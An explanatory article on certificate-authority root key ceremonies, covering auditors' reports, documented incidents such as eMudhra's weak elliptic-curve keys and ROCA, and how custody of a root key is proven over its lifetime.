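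Before anyone signs, the record has to account for whatever went wrong. It helps if someone who isn't operating the equipment does this job. In the domain-name system's ceremonies, an internal witness does it, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists the witness's duties. The script should also specify when to stop. In CCAT's version, if something fails before initialisation, the participants come back another day. After initialisation, the operator may wipe an HSM and start again if the witness agrees and they write down what happened. Once the root has signed the intermediate, they either keep the root certificate or wipe both HSMs and begin again with new PINs. If a stranger walks in or an unauthorised USB device appears, they treat both HSMs as compromised.

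When a CA discards a key, it makes sense to also record the key's fingerprint, so that anyone who later finds a certificate made with it can tell where the certificate came from. The participants and witnesses then sign. Packet Clearing House has them sign only at the very end, so nobody signs for a step that hasn't happened yet.

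## What the auditor's report says

Once the participants have signed the script, it usually goes into the CA's files, and outsiders have to rely on the auditor's report. The report on Let's Encrypt's ceremony of 3 September 2025 in Utah is dated 30 September and is two pages long, plus attachments. BDO, the accounting firm that watched the ceremony, addressed it to the management of the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. In a presentation to the CA/Browser Forum, WebTrust (2019) called this kind of report a key's "birth certificate". That name is a bit generous, because BDO gives an opinion on what Let's Encrypt's management stated about the key and does not certify the key itself.

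### Management's seven statements

That statement is called management's assertion. Josh Aas, the executive director, signed it on the same day as BDO's report. According to the assertion, Let's Encrypt did seven things when it generated and protected its root keys:

1. It followed the requirements for key generation and protection in its Certificate Policy and Certification Practice Statement.
2. It included appropriate, detailed procedures and controls in its key generation script, dated 3 September 2025.
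3. It maintained effective controls to give reasonable assurance that it generated and protected the keys as those documents describe.
4. It performed every procedure that the script required.
5. It generated the keys in a physically secured environment, as described in its policy.
6. It used staff in trusted roles, under multiple-person control and split knowledge.
7. It generated the keys in cryptographic modules that met the requirements it had disclosed.

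Most of this follows section 6.1.1.1 closely. The second statement goes further because it includes the point about appropriate detail, which the Forum dropped after its 2011 draft. WebTrust audits still include that point, so an auditor has grounds to refuse a favourable opinion on a script that lacks detail.

None of the seven statements includes a number. An outsider learns that several people shared control of the keys, but not how many people made a quorum, how many backups Let's Encrypt made, or where it put them. BDO may well have counted the copies, but its report doesn't give the count.

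### Why the auditor judges an assertion

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, defined an assertion in *Attest Engagements* (2016) as a declaration about whether something conforms to chosen criteria. The criteria here are those in WebTrust's criterion 4.1. An American auditor can give an opinion on the assertion or directly on what it describes. The AICPA has had separate standards for assertion-based and direct examinations since June 2022, as Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich explain in *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services*.

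The assertion puts management on record. If someone finds an undisclosed copy of Root YE in 2031, Aas will have signed a false statement, whether or not he knew it. BDO will have to defend the narrower claim that it did enough work to support its opinion. Without a written assertion, the only signature would be the auditor's. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under its *AT Section 101*, an auditor without a written assertion may still report but should restrict the report's use.

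### What BDO did

BDO describes five procedures. It studied Let's Encrypt's plan for generating the keys, and it reviewed the script against standard industry practice. During the ceremony, it tested the controls over all the private keys, including backup copies, and over the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. It watched every key generation procedure in person and compared what people did with the script. Finally, it performed "such other procedures as we considered necessary", a phrase that doesn't show what else BDO did, if anything.

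The physical observation is the most valuable of these, because it means BDO was in the room and did not work from a recording. However, the auditor of Starfield's ceremony a week earlier described its own work in almost the same words. Both firms probably started from a template, since WebTrust's task force supplies auditors with illustrative reports, according to CPA Canada's *WebTrust for Certification Authorities Principles and Criteria*. Management's assertions seem to follow a template too. Let's Encrypt's assertion describes the new roots as serving "client certificate services", an odd phrase for a hierarchy that will not issue client certificates, and IdenTrust's management had signed an assertion containing the same phrase eight months earlier.

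The report's standard wording contains very little about what happened in Utah. BDO does not give the model of the HSM or the number of auditors present, and does not mention anything that went wrong. The wording isn't false, though, and an auditor who signs it is answerable for it.

### Reasonable assurance and material respects

BDO's opinion is one sentence long. It is that management's assertion "is fairly stated, in all material respects".

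That sentence rests on the standard of reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* describes the auditor's aim in an examination as reasonable assurance that the subject is free from material misstatement. Nobody attaches a percentage to it. Management states that its controls gave reasonable assurance about the keys, and BDO in turn has reasonable assurance that management's statement is fair.

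An error is material if it could reasonably change the decision of somebody using the report. In a company's accounts, an auditor can set this threshold as a sum of money and largely ignore smaller errors, but a key ceremony has no equivalent measure. A mistyped room number in the log would presumably be immaterial, while one undisclosed export of the key would be material, however brief. The auditor has to judge cases in between, such as a custodian who steps outside for two minutes with a card. BDO does not publish the log or a list of deviations, so outsiders can't see which ones it considered immaterial.

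An honest and competent auditor can therefore be wrong. BDO planned its work around the risk of misstatement "whether due to fraud or error", but it probably would not have noticed if someone had expertly altered an HSM at the factory.

BDO makes no representation about the quality of any Let's Encrypt service apart from key generation in Utah, or about whether those services suit a particular customer. Its opinion covers only one day, and the CA needs other reports for the later stages of the key's life.

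### How a fingerprint ties the report to a key

Attachment A identifies each root key by the root's name, its dates of validity (3 September 2025 to 2 September 2045), the certificate's SHA-256 fingerprint and a subject key identifier. The fingerprint covers the whole certificate, while the subject key identifier is normally a hash of the public key alone. Here the identifier has 40 digits and the fingerprint has 64.

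Someone who finds a certificate called Root YE in a browser in 2035 can compare its fingerprint with the one beginning E14FFCAD in BDO's report. If they match, the report covers that certificate and its key. The report may still cover the key even if the fingerprints differ, because one key can have several certificates. For example, Root YE's cross-signed certificate contains the same public key as the root certificate and can have the same subject key identifier, but its fingerprint is different because it has a different issuer and signature.

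Let's Encrypt planned eleven certificates for the ceremony, but Attachment A lists only the two self-signed roots. It omits the three cross-signatures. It also omits the six intermediates, although *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) says Let's Encrypt generated them in the same ceremony. These omissions break no rule in section 6.1.1.1, because it doesn't require an auditor's report for a CA's own subordinate keys and a cross-signature involves no new key. But BDO's opinion is not evidence about the intermediates, whose keys sign websites' certificates.

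The cross-signatures from the September ceremony turned out to be defective. Root store operators share a register called the Common CA Database (CCADB). Its policy requires a cross-signature issued since 15 June 2025 for a root dedicated to websites to include a field restricting it to that purpose. Let's Encrypt disclosed in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) that the cross-signatures lacked this field. It briefly stopped issuing certificates, then began revoking and replacing the cross-signatures on Roots X2, YR and YE. Websites' own certificates were still compliant.

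BDO's opinion was not wrong, because none of its seven statements covers whether the certificates' contents met root store policy. Staff can follow a script exactly and still produce a certificate with a missing field.

### Starfield and its list of procedures

Schellman, another American accounting firm, audited the August 2025 ceremony at Starfield Technologies and signed its report three weeks later. The report has the same seven statements and form of opinion as BDO's. The main difference is that Schellman lists every document in the script, with a version number or the date of its last update.

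This gives a later investigator something definite to ask for. Schellman could have helped further by publishing a hash of each document. Starfield holds the files, and without a hash an outsider can't check that the document it produces in ten years is the one it used.

The list has fourteen entries but covers only twelve documents, because it includes the procedures for backing up a partition and for generating a root twice each. Management's assertion contains the same two repetitions, so one party evidently copied the list from the other. The copying is harmless, but it shows how closely an auditor's description can follow its client's.

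As in Utah, the report lists fewer keys than the ceremony covered. The main script's title mentions intermediate certificates, and two of the procedures are for generating and signing them, but Schellman identifies only the three roots.

### IdenTrust and who may rely on the report

IdenTrust, a CA in Salt Lake City, generated five root keys there on 17 December 2024, each for a different purpose, such as websites, email or timestamps. Schellman's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Independent Assurance Report* (2024) opens with a page that limits its use to IdenTrust's management, the "specified user". Anyone else reads it at their own risk, "may not rely on this report" and acquires no rights against Schellman.

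The restriction makes more sense as a limit on liability than as a literal limit on who may use the report. IdenTrust's management already knew what had happened, and the people who need an independent opinion are the root store operators and, through them, everyone with a browser. IdenTrust has also put the report on its public website. A browser maker can treat the report as evidence that a professional firm watched the ceremony, but would have difficulty suing Schellman if the opinion were careless. The rule about missing assertions can't explain the restriction, since IdenTrust's management did sign an assertion.

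The report's dates are also confusing. The script is dated 13 December, the ceremony took place on the 17th, the cover is dated the 20th, and Schellman signed on 11 January 2025. A script dated four days before the ceremony is slightly better evidence of planning than one dated the same day, like Let's Encrypt's, though Let's Encrypt had published its draft certificates in July. The year alone doesn't identify the report, because IdenTrust (2024) published another about its 11 April ceremony.

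### SwissSign and the report that changed

The Swiss CA SwissSign uses TÜV Austria, an auditor that works under the ETSI scheme. *Key Ceremony Report for SwissSign AG* (2026) gives the auditor's own account of the ceremony rather than an opinion on management's assertion. According to the report, three SwissSign employees took part, each with their own credentials, two auditors observed, and the HSMs were in a bank safe.

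The ceremony was in 2022, but this version of the report, 1.3, is dated 30 March 2026. Its record of modifications lists the first version, dated 1 July 2022, and version 1.1, dated 25 March 2026 with the explanation "Minor corrections". It has no entry for version 1.2 or 1.3.

Some of the changes can be worked out from TÜV Austria's *Audit Attestation for SwissSign AG* (2022), a public letter that summarised the original report. The letter and the report were separate documents, so some of these differences may already have existed in 2022.

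| | Letter of July 2022 | Version 1.3 of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roots covered | Website root | Website root and email root |
| Auditors | One | Two |
| Dates of the ceremony | 8, 28 and 29 June 2022 | The same, plus 19 May 2022 |
| Fingerprint of the website root | Begins 1931 | Begins 288B |
| Practice statement for website certificates | Version 4.0, dated 1 July 2022 | Version 3.0, in force until 1 July 2022 |
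| ETSI standard EN 319 411-1 | Version 1.2.2 | Version 1.3.1 |
| Root store policies | No versions given | Versions dated 2023 to 2026 |

The new reference to the practice statement seems to correct an error, because the letter cited a version dated two days after the ceremony ended. The references to the root store policies, however, became less accurate. None of the versions now cited existed in June 2022, so the auditors can't have applied them at the time. Perhaps someone filled in a new template with current versions. The report uses a template dated 9 March 2026, and that month Wiedenhorst (2026) told the CA/Browser Forum in *ACAB'c update* that the ETSI auditors' council was revising its template for ceremony reports.

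The new fingerprint is a mistake, or at least misleading. *Approval of SwissSign's Root Inclusion Requests* (Wilson, 2025) announced in June 2025 that Mozilla intended to accept the root whose fingerprint begins 1931. Version 1.3 doesn't contain that value. It gives one beginning 288B, which belongs to a cross-signature on the same key by an older SwissSign root, as SwissSign's certificate profiles show (SwissSign, 2025). Both certificates have the same subject key identifier, so a reader can use it to connect them. Version 1.3 does contain that identifier, but labels it a SHA-256 fingerprint, which would have 64 digits, not 40. The fingerprint for the email root doesn't match Mozilla's either, probably for the same reason.

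SwissSign generated the root keys on 19 May 2022. The auditors arrived on 8 June, found the HSMs offline in the bank safe, and checked that the keys were on them before SwissSign issued the root certificates. TÜV Austria nevertheless writes that "the key ceremony has been witnessed in person". The natural reading is that the auditors saw SwissSign issue the root certificates but not generate the root keys.

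The auditors' check on 8 June came twenty days after the keys were generated, so, like an inspection of a five-year-old key, it could not show that nobody had copied them in between. Keeping the HSM in a bank safe is a fairly good reason to think that nobody did, but the auditors did not observe those twenty days themselves. Section 6.1.1.1 accepts a video of the generation in place of a witness. SwissSign may have complied that way, but TÜV Austria does not mention a video, so its report does not establish compliance.

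Root store operators read these documents. Mozilla's reviewer checked SwissSign's key generation papers after Achermann's request in *Add SwissSign RSA TLS Root CA 2022*, and Mozilla then accepted both roots. Both key generation audits are dated 28 June 2022 in the notice of public discussion from CCADB (2025), and nobody objected. The date 19 May does not appear in the 2022 letter.

An outsider can find the problem with SwissSign's ceremony only because TÜV Austria gave separate dates for generating the keys and issuing the certificates. The American reports contain so little detail that a similar gap might not show, so the problem doesn't mean SwissSign's ceremony was worse than the others.

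### A short test for a ceremony report

In its policy, CCADB (2026) requires audit statements to include most of what a reader needs, such as fingerprints, dates, locations and the auditors' qualifications. Six questions cover the essentials:

- Which keys does it cover? The fingerprint of the certificate in the browser should be in the report. If it isn't, the subject key identifier may show that the report lists another certificate for the same key. Subordinate keys count only if the auditor lists them.
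- Which script did the CA follow? The report should give a title, a version and a date no later than the ceremony. A published hash would be better.
- How did the auditor witness it? The auditor should state whether it was in the room or watched a video at the moment the CA generated the key, since seeing the certificate signed later is weaker evidence.
- Who was the auditor? The reader needs the firm's name and some way to check its licence or accreditation. The CCADB also requires the team's qualifications, which may be in a separate file.
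- On what date did each thing happen? Key generation, the certificate's issue, the auditor's visit and the signing of the report can be four different days. If the auditor has reissued the report, the CA should explain why.
- What does it exclude? Limits on reliance and on scope are usually explicit. Omissions, such as the number of backups, are harder to notice.

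## How witnessed ceremonies have gone wrong

A key ceremony can fail because people depart from the script, the script is wrong, the key is weak, or somebody deceives the witness. The first three are well documented because Mozilla requires CAs to report every breach of its policy. There is no publicly known case of anyone deceiving the witness at a CA's ceremony.

### A wrong command at IdenTrust

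On 29 April 2024 IdenTrust held a ceremony to create a certificate for a new subordinate CA. According to IdenTrust's full incident report, the operator used an in-house program that could issue both root and subordinate certificates, depending on a parameter in the command. At 15:00 the operator entered the wrong parameter, and the program produced a self-signed root certificate. (The preliminary report gave the date as 30 April.)

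The accidental certificate contained the public key of an existing root, IdenTrust Commercial Root CA 1, under the name meant for the subordinate, so the mistake did not create a new root key. IdenTrust never put the certificate into service. One participant in the public discussion argued that it was harmless because software ignores such certificates when it builds a chain, but a root key that browsers trusted had still signed a certificate nobody had approved.

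A witness was present but did not notice the wrong command until the certificate existed. IdenTrust does not mention an auditor, and section 6.1.1.1 recommends but does not require one for a CA's own subordinate CAs. The witness was probably an employee, because IdenTrust concluded that its ceremony witnesses needed regular reminder training.

The operator realised the mistake almost at once and started a second ceremony five minutes later, this time with the right parameter. IdenTrust's compliance team heard about it an hour after that. IdenTrust disclosed both certificates on 3 May and revoked the accidental one on 7 May. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, another CA, asked whether the operator should have carried on so quickly. IdenTrust answered that the operator and the witness had paused to discuss the error and agreed on the correction. Five minutes is not long for that, and both of them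 had just missed the error. If the script had specified when to stop, they would not have had to decide.

The second certificate was also defective. It contained a "user notice", a piece of text that the Baseline Requirements do not allow. IdenTrust had made a trial version on 16 April and run it through a linter, a program that checks certificates against the rules, but the linter found no errors. Katerbarg spotted the notice after the disclosure, and IdenTrust had to revoke the new subordinate as well. The operator had caught the wrong command within minutes, but neither the operator nor the witness had noticed this fault in the plan, and the rehearsal had not revealed it.

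IdenTrust split its program into one for roots and one for subordinates, so that the operator chooses between them before the ceremony. It also considered switching to Let's Encrypt's ceremony program but decided that this would bring no significant improvement. Mathew Hodson, another participant, suggested that the real ceremony automatically run the commands that had already worked in the rehearsal. His suggestion seems better because it would prevent most typing errors, not only this one, though it would also have reproduced the user notice exactly.

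### A missing field at Let's Encrypt

The defect in the cross-signatures from Let's Encrypt's September 2025 ceremony came from the plan, since nobody is known to have departed from the script. The cross-signatures lacked the extended key usage field, which should have contained the value "serverAuth". This broke a CCADB rule that had taken effect 33 days before the draft certificates appeared.

Reviewers could probably have seen the fault in the drafts, because Let's Encrypt makes its real configuration files by mechanically transforming the public ones. If the drafts had been correct, somebody would have had to remove the field between July and September. The July exchange doesn't settle the question. Gable discussed the same field on the six intermediates, which would leave out the value for client certificates, but neither he nor Szőke, who replied, mentioned it for the cross-signatures.

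Anyone could have found the fault once Let's Encrypt had published the finished certificates, but it came to light 247 days after the ceremony. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt announced that it had "been made aware of a potential incident", which suggests somebody else noticed first. It stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC and resumed at 21:03, after switching back to its older roots, according to the status notices reproduced in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026).

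The repair was fairly easy. The forum thread *Today (re)issued Certificates from Issuer YR2 have a Revoked Cert in Chain* quotes a replacement cross-signature for Root YR, dated 13 May 2026, that keeps the original expiry date. Let's Encrypt also advised some websites to renew their certificates early.

A more attentive auditor in the room would have helped only if the auditor had also checked the certificates against the CCADB's policy, which doesn't require a ceremony. In October 2020, IdenTrust discovered during a final review before production that two of its new subordinate certificates lacked the extended key usage field. IdenTrust had already signed them, so the review came later than it should have, but no customer depended on them yet.

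A CA has to check rules in several documents, which makes an omission more likely. The Forum has begun to bring some of them together. In September 2026 it copied the CCADB's requirements for cross-certificates into its own rules for email certificates.

A reviewer can find some faults in a plan only by checking the new certificate against a map of the whole hierarchy. In August 2026 Chrome's root programme told the Japanese CA SECOM that a cross-certificate it had issued had brought subordinate CAs run by another organisation, JPRS, into Chrome's root store without permission. A cross-certificate extends trust to everything already beneath the CA that receives it, which in this case included the JPRS subordinates.

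### A private key equal to 4

The Indian CA eMudhra held a ceremony on 30 April 2025 that produced certificates for eight subordinate CAs, six for websites and two for signing software. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) worked out one CA's private key from its public certificate and showed that it was the number 4. The other seven keys were 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

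These were keys on the P-384 curve, where the private key is a number *d* and the public key is the point *d* × *G*. *G* is a fixed public point, and multiplying it by *d* means adding it to itself *d* times under the curve's rules. A random *d* has about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, too many to search, but if *d* is below 256, an attacker can compute *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, and reach the public key in at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second. A certificate with such a key still passes every structural check, because even a small multiple such as 4*G* is a valid point on the curve.

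Hochstein (2026) quotes eMudhra's explanations in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*. The company intended to export the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, so it approved a deviation from its usual script to test the export. The HSM generated a proper key for each CA. The script then wrapped the key (encrypted it for transport), unwrapped it and imported it back into the HSM. This left two objects with the same label for each CA, holding different keys, one of them weak. eMudhra used the weak key in the certificate request, and its root signed that key. Sectigo's root signed the same weak keys in May.

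eMudhra's two accounts don't quite agree. In the earlier one, faulty code created a second key pair inside the HSM, while in a later answer to Google the weak keys were the re-imported copies. The values would fit an import that kept one of each key's 48 bytes and set the rest to zero, but that is a guess. eMudhra had not found the faulty step when it wrote the earlier account, and it has since engaged the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, as webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reports. So far the evidence points to the script and not to the HSM's random number generator.

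The passages Hochstein quotes mention "participants" but no auditor. Section 6.1.1.1 did not require one for eMudhra's own subordinates. But once Sectigo signed the keys, they also belonged to subordinates of a root run by an unaffiliated company. On a plain reading, the section's stricter duties then applied to keys that eMudhra had already made. emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, published a ceremony report for its 2024 roots, but that report covers other keys.

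An auditor in the room would have seen people follow an approved script, but comparing two hashes would have exposed the problem. The witness writes down the hash of the public key when the HSM generates it, then checks that the key in the certificate request has the same hash. This catches any substitution, whether the second key is weak or strong. eMudhra tested its export procedure, but evidently nobody compared the key that came back with the one that went out.

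### How the weak keys came to light

Two events in May 2025 might have led someone to the weak keys. First, eMudhra filed an incident report because it had disclosed an issuing CA's certificate from that day's ceremony on 9 May, two days after Mozilla's deadline. Then on 29 May it generated revocation lists for six subordinate CAs by hand, and the signatures on them did not verify. eMudhra attributed this to using the wrong private key. One would expect this failure if an HSM held two different keys under one label, since a signature made with the strong key would not match a certificate for the weak one. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the later incident, links to the earlier one, but the connection is unproven.

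The discovery came on 17 October 2026, 535 days after the ceremony. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a researcher called Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the signatures to the root store operators as proof.

Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, Apple on the 19th, and Microsoft on the 20th. eMudhra revoked them within 14 hours of the report, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Mozilla also removed the root that had signed them. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business.

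Nobody knows whether anyone misused the keys. Certificate Transparency's public logs contain no website certificates from these CAs, and the main browsers reject unlogged certificates. But many other programs, such as the download tool curl, check neither the logs nor revocation by default. An attacker could have used a forged certificate against them at any time after the certificates became public.

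eMudhra could have accounted for every device, card and backup and still have been wrong about who had the keys, because each certificate gave its private key away. A record of copies supports a claim of exclusive control only if the secret can't be worked out from what the CA publishes.

### The gap in section 6.1.1

The CA/Browser Forum's Server Certificate Working Group discussed the incident on 22 October. According to the published minutes, the chair, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, noted that section 6.1.6 sets quality checks for RSA keys but no explicit check for small private keys on elliptic curves. Gable pointed out more broadly that section 6.1.1.3 requires a CA to reject weak keys from its customers, but section 6.1.1.1 has no equivalent rule for the keys a CA generates for itself. Neither section covers a CA that cross-signs another CA's weak key, as Sectigo did.

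He suggested requiring the same checks on all keys, whether a CA's or a customer's. Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon added that the rules should specify that the checks be run before signing. Zacharopoulos agreed to draft a ballot, but none had appeared among the CA/Browser Forum's posts by 5 November.

Gable had already added a check to ZLint, a widely used linter, that flags private keys below 256. He called this limit arbitrary, and a private key of 300 would pass. A broader check can cover every value below 2³², about 4.3 billion, in roughly 65,536 steps per key. It treats the private key *d* as 65,536*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are both below 65,536. The checker first makes a table of *b* × *G* for every possible *b*, which it can reuse for every key. For each public key, it then tries the values of *a* in turn, subtracting 65,536*a* × *G* from the public key and looking for the result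 in the table. A match reveals *a* and *b*, and therefore the private key.

Gable thought this might be too slow for customers' keys, which CAs receive in huge numbers. But a CA makes only a few keys of its own every few years, so it could spend an hour on each.

CAs have resisted explicit lists of weak keys before. In 2023, CAs voted fourteen to four against a proposal on three known weaknesses, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC059v2*. eMudhra and Let's Encrypt both voted no. The proposal would not have prevented the 2025 incident, because it concerned customers' requests and did not deal with small elliptic-curve keys.

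### ROCA

One of the three weaknesses in that ballot was ROCA, a flaw in the devices themselves. Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed it in October 2017. Chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys since at least 2012. Some of the products were certified under FIPS 140-2 and the Common Criteria, the two schemes that the Baseline Requirements rely on for CAs' hardware. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

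An RSA public key contains the product *N* of two secret primes, which should be random. To save time, Infineon's software picked only primes of the form

*p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)*

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are the only parts that vary. The primes therefore had far less randomness than their length suggested. An attacker could try possible values of the second term and recover the rest of the prime with a known mathematical method. For a 2,048-bit key, the researchers estimated that this would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or less than two months on a thousand.

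The same formula makes weak keys easy to recognise. Every power of 65,537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so both primes of a weak key do too, and so does *N*. An ordinary *N* can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so only one in five matches this pattern by chance. When divided by 37, a weak key can leave only 1, 10 or 26, and one ordinary key in twelve does the same. One ordinary key in sixty matches both patterns by chance, and after checks with a few more primes a false alarm is practically impossible.

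Anyone can run the check, which takes a fraction of a second and needs only the public key. But nobody could write it until the researchers had discovered the pattern. A draft from the CA/Browser Forum (2022) would have required CAs to run a ROCA detection tool on customers' keys. A witness at a ceremony with an affected chip would have seen a sealed, certified device report success and had no reason to object.

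### Deceiving the witness

Infineon's flaw was an accident, but someone who alters an HSM on purpose can create a flaw that is harder to detect, for example by making the device compute each "random" key from its serial number and a secret that only the attacker knows. The keys would pass every test in this section and any statistical test, because they look random to anyone without the secret. The attacker could compute the root key without attending the ceremony.

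An altered device can also leak a properly random key through its signatures. To sign a document with hash *h* using an elliptic-curve key, the HSM picks a fresh secret number *k*, takes a number *r* from the point *k* × *G*, and computes

*s = (h + r × d) / k*

with remainders modulo a fixed prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Someone who knows *k* can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

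*d = (s × k − h) / r*

If the attacker can predict *k*, one signature is enough, and the published root certificate contains one.

Some devices compute *k* from the private key and the document by a published method, so a given key and document always produce the same signature. As a partial defence, a CA could restore the backup to an HSM from a different manufacturer and sign the root certificate again. If the signatures differ, at least one device is not following the method. But not all HSMs can exchange keys with another manufacturer's products, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that the key itself was predictable.

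Substituted software could do harm without copying the key. While the laptop's screen showed the approved commands, an altered program could make the HSM sign an extra certificate for a subordinate CA that the attacker controls. The attacker could then issue trusted certificates for years, even with every copy of the root key in its recorded location. If the HSM kept an internal log of signatures, someone could find the extra one by comparing the log with the script.

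There is no public case of this, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because auditors who were successfully deceived would still issue an ordinary, favourable report. It is probably rare, because tampering with an HSM before a ceremony is difficult and attackers have had easier options, such as breaking into a CA's networked systems, as one did at the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011.

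### How far each kind of check reaches

| What goes wrong | Watching the ceremony | Checking the output | Testing the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| People depart from the script | Often catches it, but IdenTrust's witness was too late | Catches a wrong certificate if there is an approved draft to compare | No help |
| The script is wrong | Little help | Catches any rule that someone has put into a checking program | No help |
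| The key is weak | Little help | Catches known weaknesses | May find unknown ones, but certification missed ROCA |
| Someone deceives the witness | Catches crude substitutions, such as a wrong serial number | Catches a wrong certificate, but not a predictable key | The main defence |

Checking the output gives the most benefit for the effort. It takes little work, anyone can repeat it years later, and it could have caught the user notice, the missing field and the key equal to 4 before the CA signed anything. A CA choosing between a second auditor in the room and a day spent on better checking programs should usually choose the programs.

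But output checks can't replace the witness, because they reveal nothing about extra copies of the key.

Testing the device is the hardest to arrange, because a thorough examination may destroy it. A CA could buy five identical HSMs, have the witness choose one at random, and send the other four to a laboratory. An attacker who altered only one would have a one-in-five chance that the witness picked it, and an attacker who altered more would always leave at least one for the laboratory to find. Section 6.1.1.1 does not require any such test. The method also assumes that the laboratory can recognise an alteration, and it works poorly against a design flaw, because all five devices would share the flaw and comparing them would show no difference.

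## Keeping custody provable after the ceremony

A custodian could leak a root key by copying it the morning after a flawless ceremony. The auditor's report would still be accurate, because it covers only the day of the ceremony. WebTrust's nickname for the report, a "birth certificate", fits in this respect, since a birth certificate doesn't show where someone is now.

### One interval after another

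Years later, the CA wants to be able to claim that every copy of its root key is in a recorded place and that nobody can use any of them without a quorum. It can argue for this by induction, from two premises:

- The claim was true when the ceremony ended.
- For each interval since then, if the claim was true at the start, the records show that it was still true at the end.

The ceremony report supports the first premise. The second premise needs evidence for every interval, and the argument fails if one is missing. If a CA made a root key in 2020 and had it audited every year except 2023, the audits for 2024 and 2025 may show that the copies the CA knew about stayed in their safes. But somebody could have made another copy in 2023, and no number of later inspections of the known copies would reveal it.

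An auditor can examine an unaudited interval later, but only if the CA kept its access logs, footage and seal numbers. This mattered during the Covid-19 pandemic, when auditors couldn't travel. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* includes guidance that let an ETSI auditor carry out a new full audit once the restrictions ended, covering more than twelve months from the original start date. WebTrust auditors could inspect a site by video or use another firm's work. If neither gave them enough evidence, they had to qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

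Even an unbroken chain of audits becomes less reliable as it gets longer, because each audit gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that a copy leaks and the auditor misses it. After 15 years, the chance that no copy has leaked undetected is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, even if the ceremony was perfect.

### A report for each stage of a key's life

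WebTrust has a type of report for each stage, and Ward and Sheehy (2020), in *WebTrust for CA Update*, listed them for the CA/Browser Forum:

| Stage | Report | What the auditor covers |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Root key generation ceremony | How the CA generated the key |
| Between creation and use | Key protection | Whether the CA safeguarded the key until it went into production |
| A single date | Point in time | The design and implementation of the CA's controls |
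| Two to twelve months of operation | Period of time | The same, plus tests of whether the controls worked throughout |
| A move, or the end | Transportation, migration or destruction | What happened to the key and its hardware |

Once a key is in use, its annual audits have to be period-of-time audits. A point-in-time audit covers one date, so two of them a year apart leave nearly the whole year unexamined. Mozilla accepts a point-in-time statement as confirmation that a CA has fixed an earlier problem, but not as a replacement for the annual audit.

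The auditor has to consider the backups too. Under Mozilla's guidance, facilities include any place that has an active HSM containing CA keys or that stores a deactivated, encrypted copy of the keys. The audit statement should list each facility, at least by state or province, and whether the auditor inspected it in person. It doesn't have to identify which ones hold backups, so an outsider still can't count the copies.

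CAs sometimes generate private keys long before associating them with a CA certificate. Mozilla's *CA/Required or Recommended Practices* calls these "parked keys". A parked key has no certificate fingerprint, so the auditor identifies it by a SHA-256 hash of the public key, encoded as it would be in a certificate. When the CA issues a certificate for the key, anyone can hash the certificate's public key and look for the result in the earlier reports. If it isn't there, the CA may have certified a different key from the one it parked, which is roughly the kind of substitution that nobody noticed at eMudhra.

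In a later presentation also titled *WebTrust for CA Update*, Crawford and Dubko (2025) gave auditors two ways to report on parked keys, either in a separate report or in an appendix to the ordinary WebTrust report. Browser makers prefer the ordinary report, which makes sense because a reader then has fewer documents to check for gaps between dates.

A key is probably most exposed when it moves. If a root changes hands and its hardware moves to another site as a result, Mozilla requires the following:

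1. The auditors review a transfer plan.
2. The CA stops issuing certificates at the old site, and an audit there confirms that the root is ready to move.
3. The auditors witness the handover of the HSM or encrypted key, along with the cards or other credentials that unlock it. Somebody also films it.
4. An audit at the new site confirms that the key stayed secure throughout.

A witness and a video are both required here, whereas section 6.1.1.1 lets a CA choose between them when it creates the key. If another organisation takes over operating the root, the old operator remains responsible for the key until Mozilla has an auditor's confirmation that the transfer succeeded. The two companies should also account for the old operator's backups, because a forgotten backup could leave both of them with a working copy of the key.

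Destruction is similarly hard to prove, because an auditor can watch a technician crush an HSM but can't see whether another copy of the key exists elsewhere. Witnessing the destruction of all four recorded copies, for example, is good evidence that the key is gone only if the custody chain has no gap in which someone could have made a fifth.

### How Mozilla came to require the whole chain

Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* dates its requirement for continuous key protection and audits without gaps to June 2017. Some CAs evidently didn't know about it. In *Policy 2.6 Proposal* (March 2018), Thayer, who then worked on the policy at Mozilla, wrote that Mozilla was still receiving applications for roots without an unbroken series of audits. Thayer thought the policy's wording was vague. The Baseline Requirements also had a loophole. They required a readiness assessment before a CA issued "publicly-trusted"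 certificates, but the definition of that term left out certificates from newly created roots.

Thayer proposed that audits begin within 90 days of a root's first certificate. Ryan Sleevi, another participant, replied that he would have expected every root created since 2012 to have an unbroken series of audits already. Thayer eventually adopted stricter wording that required evidence of compliance from the root's creation.

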